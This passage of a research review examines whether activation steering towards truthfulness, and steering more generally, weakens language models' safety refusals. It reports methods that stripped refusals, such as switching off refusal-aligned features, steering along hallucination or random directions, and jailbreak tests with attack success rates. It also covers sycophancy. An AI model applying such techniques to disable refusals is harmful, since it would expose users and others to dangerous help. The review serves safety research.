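3. They kept features whose average strength rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts grew. A feature also had to be among the 1,000 largest changes in every one of 1,000 random resamplings of the test questions.
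4. They steered the worst model, which had trained only on unknown facts, with each remaining feature and kept those that raised its accuracy most.

A feature passes the third step's test for a steady trend if, for example, its average strength across the seven sets is 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. It would fail if its strength started at 0.2 and ended at 1.1 but jumped up and down in between.

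The researchers counted every answer that did not match the correct one as a hallucination. This is a broad definition, but they had not trained the models to abstain, so errors were generally fluent wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on the questions that they used to choose the features:

| Model | Trained on known facts only | Trained on unknown facts only | The same, with the best feature steered |
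|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

Changing one feature recovered 39% of the lost accuracy in Llama, 21% in Gemma and 38% in Mistral. The gains mostly held on new questions, where accuracy rose by an average of 21.2% of its starting value across the best features, compared with 23.0% on the original questions. The changes to the models' activations were also much smaller than those made by Ferrando and colleagues. For the ten best Llama features in each group, they ranged from 10% to 70% of the average activation's length.

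As a control, Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered with features that had shown no trend during fine-tuning. Steering with most of these features reduced accuracy, so the gains depend on which features are steered.

Of the facts that the steered models got right again, the model trained only on known facts could also answer 72 to 87%. This suggests that fine-tuning had blocked access to some stored knowledge without erasing it. A caption in the paper describes the figure as the share of lost accuracy that steering restored, but the accuracies in the table show that this is wrong.

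It is less clear that steering reverses what fine-tuning did. In Llama and Mistral, the best feature to steer had become weaker as the share of unknown facts grew, and weakening it further produced the gain. If losing that feature had caused the errors, we would expect strengthening it to work best. Even where steering did oppose the change from fine-tuning, the best strength took the feature well past its level in the healthier model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism of forgetting, and suggest that later layers may tolerate a range of disturbances.

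The gains were also concentrated in a few kinds of question. For one Llama feature, which activates on text about cities and countries, 56.5% of the benefit came from questions about country of origin. A general "hallucination feature" would presumably help with a wider range of questions.

### Changing the question instead

SAE features can also guide changes to the prompt. In *SAFE*, Abdaljalil, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to detect likely hallucinations and enrich the user's query. They tested the system on two models and four datasets designed to assess hallucination, and report accuracy gains of up to 29.45%.

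Rewriting the query avoids the risk that steering will push the model's activations into an unusual state. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a clearer question can help a model for reasons unrelated to the features that prompted the rewrite. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that those features cause hallucination.

For the trade-off between truthfulness and safety, the main limitation of this work is that none of the experiments tested whether a model that invents less also becomes more willing to help with a harmful request. Ferrando and colleagues counted knowledge refusals. Lindsey and colleagues tested their changes to the known-answer features on harmless questions about sports and academic papers. Dimakopoulos and colleagues used base models, which had not been trained to refuse requests.

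### Is steering with SAE features precise?

Researchers who use SAE steering hope that a single feature affects a single behaviour, so that they could reduce hallucination without changing anything else. Whether this works depends partly on how they choose the feature. Dimakopoulos and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. The features that are easiest to interpret, or whose strength differs most between two groups of prompts, are not necessarily the right ones.

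*MoRFI* supports this point. Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared their selected features with a simpler ranking, based on the difference in average strength between the model trained on known facts and the one trained on unknown facts. Only 18 to 41% of the features chosen by the simpler ranking were also in their selection. Most of the top features that appeared only in the simpler ranking did not improve accuracy when steered, and that ranking missed five of the twelve best features in the study. A large difference in strength is therefore a poor guide to what a feature does, so the observational evidence also needs to be treated with care.

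Choosing features by their effects does not show that an SAE is better than simpler tools. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares an SAE method with a simpler one, dense steering, by testing how well each stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests. Success would be bad for users, but it shows how much control each method has. Both methods started from the same refusal direction, computed by subtracting averages. Dense steering pushed the model along this direction. The SAE method ranked features by their cosine similarity with the direction and switched off the top 50, 100 and so on up to 3,200.

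The SAE for Gemma 2 9B has about 16,000 features, and the strongest setting switched off a fifth of them, which is hardly a sparse intervention. This setting also produced a lot of incoherent text, some of which the safety classifier marked as unsafe. Luo and colleagues therefore counted a response as a success only if it was both unsafe and coherent, and checked the main results with a second classifier.

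A fair comparison must also hold the size of the change to the activations constant. When Luo and colleagues matched the total change in Gemma 2 9B, the SAE method appeared more efficient. But the dense method spread its change over every layer, while the SAE method concentrated it in one. If the total were 42 units, for example, dense steering would change each of the model's 42 layers by one unit, and the SAE method would change layer 20 by all 42.

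When the researchers applied dense steering only at the SAE's layer, the result reversed. At every steering strength they compared, dense steering produced coherent harmful answers more often than SAE steering did, by up to 29 percentage points. The same happened when they restricted the dense direction to the space spanned by the chosen SAE features. At high strengths, SAE steering also damaged the model's general abilities more than dense steering did.

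Results in the other models were mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the SAE method did much better than dense steering across all layers, but the same comparison was misleading in Gemma 2 9B, so it is inconclusive for these models too. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the apparent successes of SAE steering disappeared under the second classifier, and the model's reasoning collapsed. Ferrando and colleagues got their strongest result in a chat model of the same size. They changed one feature instead of hundreds and measured a different behaviour, but they did not report a comparable check on the model's other abilities.

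Luo and colleagues also found that no single feature worked as a switch for safety refusal. Dense steering did less harm to the model's abilities when the goal was to add refusals rather than remove them. A study by He and colleagues used selected SAE features to steer Qwen3 models towards refusal, but it aimed to make them refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. It therefore showed control over refusal but did not test whether steering could make the models refuse only harmful requests.

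Better ways of combining features may help. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, builds a steering vector by comparing how often each feature is active on two sets of text. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p$ of one set and $q$ of the other, the information it gives about which set a text came from is

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p) - \frac{1}{2}H(q)$$

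where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active on 80% of one set and 20% of the other gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A feature that is equally common in both gives zero. The method adds features one at a time, choosing the one that should bring the model's overall pattern of active features closest to the target's. It skips candidates that would take the pattern too far from that of general text.

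Morise tested this on a task with no connection to facts. The model had to write a question about a given topic, and steering alone had to determine which of seven kinds of question it wrote, such as one about causes or one about alternatives. Another language model then judged the kind of question and its fluency. These are average shares of questions of the intended kind in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, calculated from the paper's scores for each kind:

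| Method | All seven kinds | Without questions about scope |
|---|---|---|
| Morise's method, layer 31 | 95% | 95% |
| Earlier SAE method, layer 31 | 88% | 93% |
| Asking for the kind in the prompt | 82% | 91% |

The new method scores higher, but much of its lead comes from questions about scope, where prompting succeeded only 25.5% of the time. The steering scores are also the best over a range of strengths, which inflates them. The test also left out a simple difference-of-averages direction, which did very well against SAEs in Luo and colleagues' work.

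A smaller experiment used the method to make Llama 3.1 8B respond more safely to jailbreaks. One version of the method got the highest overall safety score of the steering methods that Morise compared. Only four of its ten most influential features responded to dangerous content or to phrases of compliance and refusal. The other six were active on ordinary conversational wording such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". If features like these help produce safe responses, choosing refusal features by what they seem to mean could miss a good part of what keeps a model safe.

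## Steering towards truth and measuring safety refusal

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether steering a model towards truthful answers weakens its safety refusals, which the feature-steering studies did not test. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct while it ran, using two existing truthfulness methods and a hallucination direction of their own, and counted its unsafe responses to the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongREJECT. The attack success rate, which is the share of requests that got an unsafe response, rose each time. None of these interventions uses a sparse autoencoder.

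### ITI and TruthX

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li, Patel and colleagues published in 2023, steers attention heads. It first trains a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the heads whose probes are most accurate. While the model writes, ITI adds a vector that points from false answers towards true ones to the output of each selected head.

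TruthX, which Zhang, Yu and Feng published in 2024, edits activations in a learned "truthful space". An ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder turns each activation into two codes, one for what the text means and one for whether it is true. TruthX shifts the truth code towards its average for true answers, and the decoder converts this shift into a change to the activation. This is meant to make the answer truer without changing its subject.

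According to Mahmoud and colleagues, both methods significantly improve accuracy on TruthfulQA but also raise the attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongREJECT above the unsteered model's. Their bar chart of attack success rates omits the accuracy gains, so it doesn't show how much the attack success rate rises under either method for each point of accuracy gained.

They also applied ITI to three chat models from the older Llama 2 family:

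| ASR with ITI | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 25.96% | 8.85% | 20.58% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.74% | 23.64% | 8.31% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the same trend holds at larger scales. But the table has no figures for the unsteered models, so it can't show that ITI raised the ASR. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 0% on HarmBench for the unsteered 7B model, so ITI probably did make that model less safe. The larger models may well have started near zero too, but that is a guess. The ASR also has no clear pattern with model size, since the 13B model has the lowest ASR on AdvBench and the highest on StrongREJECT.

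### The rank-one hallucination direction

The experiment with their own direction is more informative, because Mahmoud and colleagues varied the strength of the push. They attached their rank-one LoRA, trained on wrong TruthfulQA answers, to the down-projection, the last matrix in an MLP. If $h$ is the vector that enters this matrix, the output with the LoRA attached is

$$W h + b\,(a \cdot h)$$

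where $a$ and $b$ are the two vectors that the LoRA learns. The direction is $b$, and the number $a \cdot h$ sets how much of it the LoRA adds. For example, if $b$ = (1, 2), an input with $a \cdot h$ = 3 adds (3, 6), and an input with $a \cdot h$ = 0.5 adds (0.5, 1). Training had to make the wrong answers more likely by this means alone, so the direction should capture something that wrong answers have in common.

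They then steered the model along this direction. A negative coefficient pushes away from the wrong answers, which Mahmoud and colleagues treat as steering towards truth. These are their full results:

| Coefficient | AdvBench ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| 0 (no steering) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| −1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| −2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
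| −3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| −4 | 68.7% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| −5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

At −5, accuracy is 11.7 points higher than without steering, but the model gives unsafe responses to about three quarters of the AdvBench requests and two thirds of the StrongREJECT ones.

Accuracy and ASR rise at different rates as steering gets stronger. Going from 0 to −2 adds 1.2 points of accuracy and 1.4 and 2.5 points of ASR on the two safety tests. Going from −2 to −3 adds 4.6 points of accuracy but 25.7 and 38.1 points of ASR. From −4 to −5, accuracy gains another 3.1 points, while the ASRs rise by only 6.1 and 5.2. Refusal seems to hold up under weak steering and then fail over a fairly narrow range of steering strengths.

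At a coefficient of −2, measured accuracy is slightly higher and most refusals remain intact. But if the scores come from the 800 held-out TruthfulQA samples that Mahmoud and colleagues mention, a score near 14% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so both the dip at −1 and the gain at −2 could be noise. Accuracy first clearly improves at −3, where the model already responds unsafely to more than a quarter of AdvBench requests. On these figures, no coefficient clearly improves accuracy with only a small loss of safety.

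Garbled text could be inflating the highest ASRs, since Luo and colleagues found that a safety classifier can mark incoherent responses as unsafe. However, accuracy was still rising at −5, which suggests that steering had not simply broken the model.

### What the accuracy score measures

The table shows a trade-off between ASR and TruthfulQA score. This is a trade-off between safety and truthfulness only if the score measures truthfulness, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

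Mahmoud and colleagues trained and tested their direction on TruthfulQA. The gain may therefore be limited to questions about popular misconceptions, or come from how the benchmark's wrong answers are worded. Testing on questions from another source would help rule out these possibilities.

The size of the held-out set is also puzzling, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and holding out 800 would leave 17 for training. Perhaps the 800 samples are question-and-answer pairs, of which there are many more. In that case, the same question could appear in both training and testing with different answers, which would make the test easier than it looks.

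The scoring method is also unclear. The unsteered model gets 14.4% here, but elsewhere the paper reports an MC1 score of 34.8% on TruthfulQA for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even the most strongly steered version, at 26.1%, falls well short of that. The paper uses a format with two options per question for a different analysis, but random guessing would get 50% in that format. The model may have written its answers freely, with a response counted only if it matched a true answer. A model that hedged or declined less often could then score higher without any gain in factual knowledge.

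This possibility matters because the paper defines a truthful model as one that gives correct answers from the knowledge it has while "minimizing unnecessary suppression of information". Mahmoud and colleagues therefore count it as a loss of truthfulness by omission when a model refuses a prompt that mentions a sensitive subject for a harmless reason, such as education. Some conflict between truthfulness and refusal follows from this definition, because a model that refuses fewer borderline requests counts as more truthful even if its statements become no more accurate.

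In their own illustration, the original model declines to answer a question about race and crime, while the "truth-seeking" version gives crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which would almost never happen with real statistics, so the model most likely hallucinated them.

The definition of truthfulness does not explain the rise in ASR, though. AdvBench and StrongREJECT consist of requests that are meant to be harmful, and Llama Guard classifies the responses without using any definition of truthfulness, so the steered model did become less safe. It is unclear whether the model also became more truthful, and whether the move towards truth caused its refusals to weaken.

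### Would any push of the same size do this?

The dose table doesn't include a random direction of equal length, the usual control for large pushes, or any positive coefficient above 1. If a coefficient of +5, which pushes towards hallucination, also produced an ASR of 70%, the size of the push would explain the ASR better than its direction would.

The model's low ASR without steering makes such a control more important. The unsteered model gives unsafe responses to about four AdvBench requests and one StrongREJECT request. The ASR can hardly fall further, so an intervention that disturbed refusal at random could only raise it. Any model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has this problem, which makes a harmful side effect much easier to detect than a helpful one.

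Korznikov and colleagues report in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) that steering in random directions can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that steering with harmless SAE features has a comparable effect. The ASRs of 2.2% and 2.8% at a coefficient of −2 fall within this range. Values of 60% to 75% are far above it, which suggests that steering along the hallucination direction raises harmful compliance more than steering in a typical random direction. The comparison is rough because the effect of random steering depends on the model and on the size of the change to its activations. The coefficients in the dose table are not enough to determine that size, which also depends on the length of the steering vector.

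Steering for purposes unrelated to truth can also have large effects on refusal. Xiong and colleagues used harmless examples to build two vectors, one to make models comply more readily with harmless instructions and another to make them answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Each vector raised the ASR on plain harmful requests in all three models tested, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The compliance result is unsurprising, but a preference for JSON has no obvious connection with safety. If a formatting vector can weaken refusal, a loss of refusal after truthfulness steering is weak evidence of a special conflict between truthfulness and safety.

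The loss may also depend on how researchers build the vector. In a preliminary experiment, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts as well as harmless instructions in the data for their compliance vector. The new vector weakened safety less and still reduced unnecessary refusals. Nobody seems to have tried this with a truthfulness vector, but the result suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable.

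### Overlap with the refusal direction

Some vectors may weaken refusal more than others because they point partly against the model's refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this idea in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and hallucination by averaging the difference in activations between answers that show the trait and answers that do not. They measured ASR on 100 harmful requests, with multipliers $m$ from −1.5 to 1.5.

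For each vector they calculated how fast the ASR changed as the multiplier rose:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

For example, if the ASR is 15% at −1.5 and 60% at 1.5, the slope is 15 points per unit. They then fitted a straight line to predict this slope from the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction:

$$\text{slope} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat{r})$$

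Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If overlap matters, $\gamma_1$ should be negative, because vectors that point towards refusal should lower the ASR. In Qwen2.5 7B, $\gamma_1$ was −125, so if two vectors' cosines with $\hat{r}$ differ by 0.1, the line predicts a slope 12.5 points lower for the one that points more towards refusal.

The relationship was strong in five of the six models. To test whether the overlap causes the change in ASR, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, much as Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from their model's weights. The last column of the table gives the resulting fall in the average size of the ASR change, whether up or down:

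| Model | Correlation between cosine and slope | Variance explained | Reduction after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 87% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 91% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 88% | 19% |

The overlap predicts very well which vectors weaken refusal, except in the smallest model, but removing it leaves at least three quarters of the effect. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector at right angles to one can still overlap with others. Alternatively, later layers may turn the edited vector back into one that works against refusal. The overlap may also predict damage partly because it correlates with some other property of the vectors.

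The correlations are less reliable than they look. The smallest model's correlation and p-value imply a sample of only about nine vectors. All the correlations in the table come from requests with one kind of jailbreak wording, where steering had its clearest effect. On plain harmful requests, which Mahmoud and colleagues used, steering typically changed the ASR by less than 15 points in either direction. An increase of 74 points on AdvBench is far outside the usual range for the vectors in this study, although the models and steering strengths differ.

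Overlap with the refusal direction does not easily explain why steering in random directions can also weaken refusal. Activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

Xiong and colleagues offer a different explanation, which concerns the first few words of the response. Safety training may work mostly by making a model start with a refusal, which it then tends to continue. They compared the next-token probabilities of the original and steered models and found that these differed most over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests. Steering could therefore weaken safety refusals by making the model less likely to start with one, even if it changes little later in the response.

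They also found that steering moved the activations for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones. If a model refuses when some score $w \cdot x$ is high enough, steering changes the score to

$$w \cdot (x + \alpha v) = w \cdot x + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

This is close to the overlap explanation, with $w$ in place of the refusal direction, so the two accounts are compatible. Overlap might determine how far a vector moves the model away from refusing, and this might take effect in the first few tokens. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. These percentages are weak evidence, because the method Xiong and colleagues used to draw the plot distorts distances.

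Nobody has settled which account fits the hallucination direction. A direct test would measure its cosine similarity with the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, remove the overlap, and repeat the measurements in the dose table. Mahmoud and colleagues instead looked for attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal.

False refusals would also be useful to measure. Li and colleagues found that a vector pointing against refusal also made Qwen models decline fewer harmless requests, while one pointing towards refusal made them decline many more. If the hallucination direction behaves similarly, steering away from hallucination may simply make the model more willing to answer all kinds of questions. That could raise both the ASR and a TruthfulQA score that penalises hedging.

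### Hallucination steering in SteeringSafety

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, provides some independent evidence. It applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured the side effects across 18 datasets covering refusal of harmful requests, bias, political views, reasoning and several other kinds of behaviour.

They steered separately against intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the text in the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which have no support in the prompt or the training data. They also used TruthfulQA, the benchmark Mahmoud and colleagues rely on, but they treated it as a test of misconceptions, not hallucination.

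Siu and colleagues measure success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If a model avoids hallucination on 60% of prompts and steering raises this to 80%, it has achieved half of the possible improvement, so its effectiveness is 0.5:

$$\frac{y_{\text{steered}} - y}{1 - y} = \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.5$$

They summarise side effects in a number called entanglement, which is the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

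$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

This number can be small even when safety falls sharply. If the refusal score fell by 30 points and 14 other scores stayed the same, entanglement would be √(0.3²/15), or about 0.08. Squaring also discards the sign, so an improvement in safety counts as much as an equal decline. The results for individual datasets are therefore more useful for judging the trade-off.

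In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts too much. Under this limit, successful hallucination steering generally had small side effects. Removing the limit allowed stronger effects on hallucination and refusal, but often more than doubled entanglement.

A third setting, conditional steering, has no such limit but steers the model only when a prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. This usually reduced side effects, but Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Steering it against intrinsic hallucination left it "partially jailbroken", more biased and worse at moral judgments. Llama 3.1 8B is a close successor to the model that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, so this result comes closest to independently confirming theirs.

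It still falls short of a replication, because avoiding intrinsic hallucination is not the same as telling the truth. In one of the three tests, the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, and the model has to answer from the prompt. Steering towards success on this test may make a model go along with whatever the user supplies. Weakened refusal would then be less surprising, and would tell us little about a model that states more true facts.

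Steering against hallucination was also difficult. For each method and model, Siu and colleagues divided effectiveness by entanglement, and the ratio was below 1 in 13 of 15 cases. In Gemma 2 2B, it was negative for four of the five methods, which means those methods made hallucination worse on average. We can't measure the side effects of reducing hallucination with a method that fails to reduce it. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may explain the side effects, since moving along one direction would disturb others that overlap with it.

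### Adding the hallucination direction during training

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in the opposite direction, although it steered the models during fine-tuning. Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on data that teaches them to hallucinate. In some runs they also added a hallucination vector to the activations throughout training, then removed it before testing. The idea is that if the vector already makes the model hallucinate, training will change the weights less to produce hallucinations.

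The table compares HarmBench ASR after ordinary fine-tuning with ASR after fine-tuning with the vector at its greatest strength. The last column gives the models' hallucination scores after training with the vector:

| Model | ASR, no vector | ASR, with vector | Hallucination score, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

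Hallucination fell somewhat in all three models, and harmful compliance fell much more. So a method that reduces hallucination does not have to weaken refusal. Most of the drop in harmful compliance came at low steering strengths, where the models still hallucinated almost as much as before, so greater truthfulness is unlikely to have caused it.

Much of the benefit may have come from preventing damage that the training data would have done. Without the vector, models trained on hallucination data had ASRs of 61% to 91%, compared with 8% to 48% for the same models trained on sycophancy data. The improvement also depended on the test. At the higher strengths, the Qwen models' HarmBench ASR approached zero, but they still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe requests on XSTest. Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the original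 models at inference time, which is closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' method, but they did not measure safety in that condition.

The two studies don't easily fit a simple trade-off between truth and safety. Steering a model strongly away from wrong answers weakened its refusals in one study, and training models to hallucinate seems to have weakened theirs in the other. Both results would make sense if refusal depends on the model staying close to its original state, so that a large enough change towards or away from truth can weaken refusal.

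## Evidence that truthfulness and refusal can rise together

A model might make up answers because it complies too readily with requests. The same tendency could lead it to help with harmful requests, in which case reducing that tendency should improve both truthfulness and safety. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *H-Neurons*, based on experiments with a tiny share of the neurons in six chat models.

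### Neurons that predict wrong answers

The neurons in question are the hidden units of the MLPs. Each unit has a fixed vector, which it multiplies by a strength that depends on the input, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors. Gao and colleagues looked for units that contribute unusually much while a model writes a wrong answer:

1. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, leaving out those where it said it didn't know.
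2. GPT-4o marked the tokens that held the answer itself, such as a name, as opposed to filler like "The answer is".
3. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, averaged separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens.
4. They trained a logistic regression to pick out the answer tokens of wrong answers. A penalty pushed most neurons' weights to zero, and those left with positive weights became the "H-Neurons".

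If neuron $j$ has strength $z_j$ and fixed vector $w_j$, and $h$ is the whole output of the MLP, the contribution in step 3 is

$$\frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert_2}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

For example, a neuron with strength 0.5 and a vector of length 0.4 adds a vector of length 0.2. If the MLP's output has length 10, the contribution is 0.02.

Gao and colleagues set the size of the penalty partly by checking how well the model answered TriviaQA questions with the chosen neurons switched off. The selection therefore favoured neurons the model did not need for such questions. The H-Neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B had roughly nine.

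To test detection, the researchers compared the H-Neurons with an equal number of random neurons. They used TriviaQA, general questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about things that don't exist. Each test set was half hallucinated, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives the accuracy with random neurons and then with H-Neurons:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
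|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 / 78.4 | 56.1 / 71.5 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 / 81.0 | 56.8 / 71.3 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 / 76.9 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 68.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 / 70.1 | 53.0 / 63.3 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 / 82.7 | 58.9 / 67.2 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

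On the three sets of real questions, the H-Neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points in every model. The paper claims the same for the questions about invented things, but in Llama 3.1 8B the H-Neurons did worse on those than guessing. Results on the invented things are also harder to interpret, because a good response presumably has to decline or challenge the question, so a detector could do well just by telling refusals from answers. This might be why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral 7B.

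### Scaling the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the strengths of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models ran. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples them. They measured how often the models went along with four kinds of prompt:

- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats. The model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
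- FaithEval supplies a passage that contradicts known facts. The model complies if it answers from the passage.
- The sycophancy test challenges the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The jailbreak test adds jailbreak wordings to 390 forbidden questions. The model complies if GPT-4o judges its response harmful, so this rate is an ASR.

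Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. Amplifying the neurons made models accept more false premises, abandon more correct answers and give more harmful responses, and suppressing them did the opposite. The ASR on the jailbreak test started high enough to fall, whereas in Mahmoud and colleagues' dose table it started near zero.

The effects were fairly small. Compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 points per unit of the scaling factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 points in the three larger ones. If the rise were linear, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only 2 or 3 points. These averages cover all four tests, so they don't show how much of the change was in safety.

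The upward trend had exceptions. On FalseQA and the jailbreak test, some models' compliance fluctuated or dropped at intermediate factors. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, sycophancy rose and then declined as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling may push the model's activations outside their usual range. This is plausible, but the same effect could also cause some of the increases, and the researchers don't seem to have scaled random neurons to check.

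### Why over-compliance predicts the opposite of a trade-off

Gao and colleagues explain these results by over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user's request at the expense of truth or safety. A model over-complies when it invents someone's birthday instead of admitting ignorance, or when it explains how to make a weapon to a user who asks. If one tendency drives both behaviours, weakening it should reduce both.

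Mahmoud and colleagues got the opposite result, but the two studies may have measured different errors. Gao and colleagues selected their neurons on questions that the model consistently got wrong, where the honest answer is usually "I don't know". Mahmoud and colleagues' TruthfulQA scoring may have penalised that response. A model that becomes less likely to answer could therefore improve on Gao and colleagues' questions but score lower on TruthfulQA.

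On the over-compliance account, a less compliant model should also decline more harmless requests and more questions that it could have answered. Son and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a model to abstain. Gao and colleagues measured neither, though they acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough and that reducing hallucination without making models less helpful remains a challenge. The scaling test doesn't show whether truthfulness and refusal can rise together at a constant level of helpfulness.

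FaithEval is a doubtful measure of over-compliance, because Siu and colleagues counted the same kind of behaviour as a success. Whether it is a success or over-compliance depends on what the user wants.

The origin of the H-Neurons poses another difficulty. Classifiers trained on the chat models also detected hallucinations in the corresponding base models, and fine-tuning had changed the H-Neurons less than most others. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons emerge during the initial training, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. But a base model has not yet learned to serve a user, so at that stage the neurons may represent something more like guessing, which later training connects to compliance.

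Two other studies give some reason to doubt that over-compliance is a single tendency behind both problems. In the small model Qwen3.5-2B, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that switching off 20 neurons stopped the model from giving in to a user's challenges, which it had done on 36.7% of 30 factual questions. But the model also needed about ten of these neurons to correct false claims. If over-compliance were the cause, we would expect a model that gives in less to correct more. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports different internal patterns for sycophancy and for failures to refuse, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Sycophancy was associated with a broad weakening of independent judgment, while failures to refuse were associated with a shift towards generating step-by-step procedures.

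### A re-examination of the H-Neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same family. Detection still worked, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and somewhat lower scores in MedGemma.

The identity of the neurons was much less certain. When two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier can use either one, and the penalty that Gao and colleagues used tends to keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron outside the selection. With a different penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons.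 The H-Neurons are therefore probably a sample from larger groups of correlated neurons. If so, switching off a few of them may leave most of the signal in place, which could help explain why the effects are small.

Cavus and colleagues also scaled the neurons and measured the share of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Neurons off | Unchanged | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
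| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

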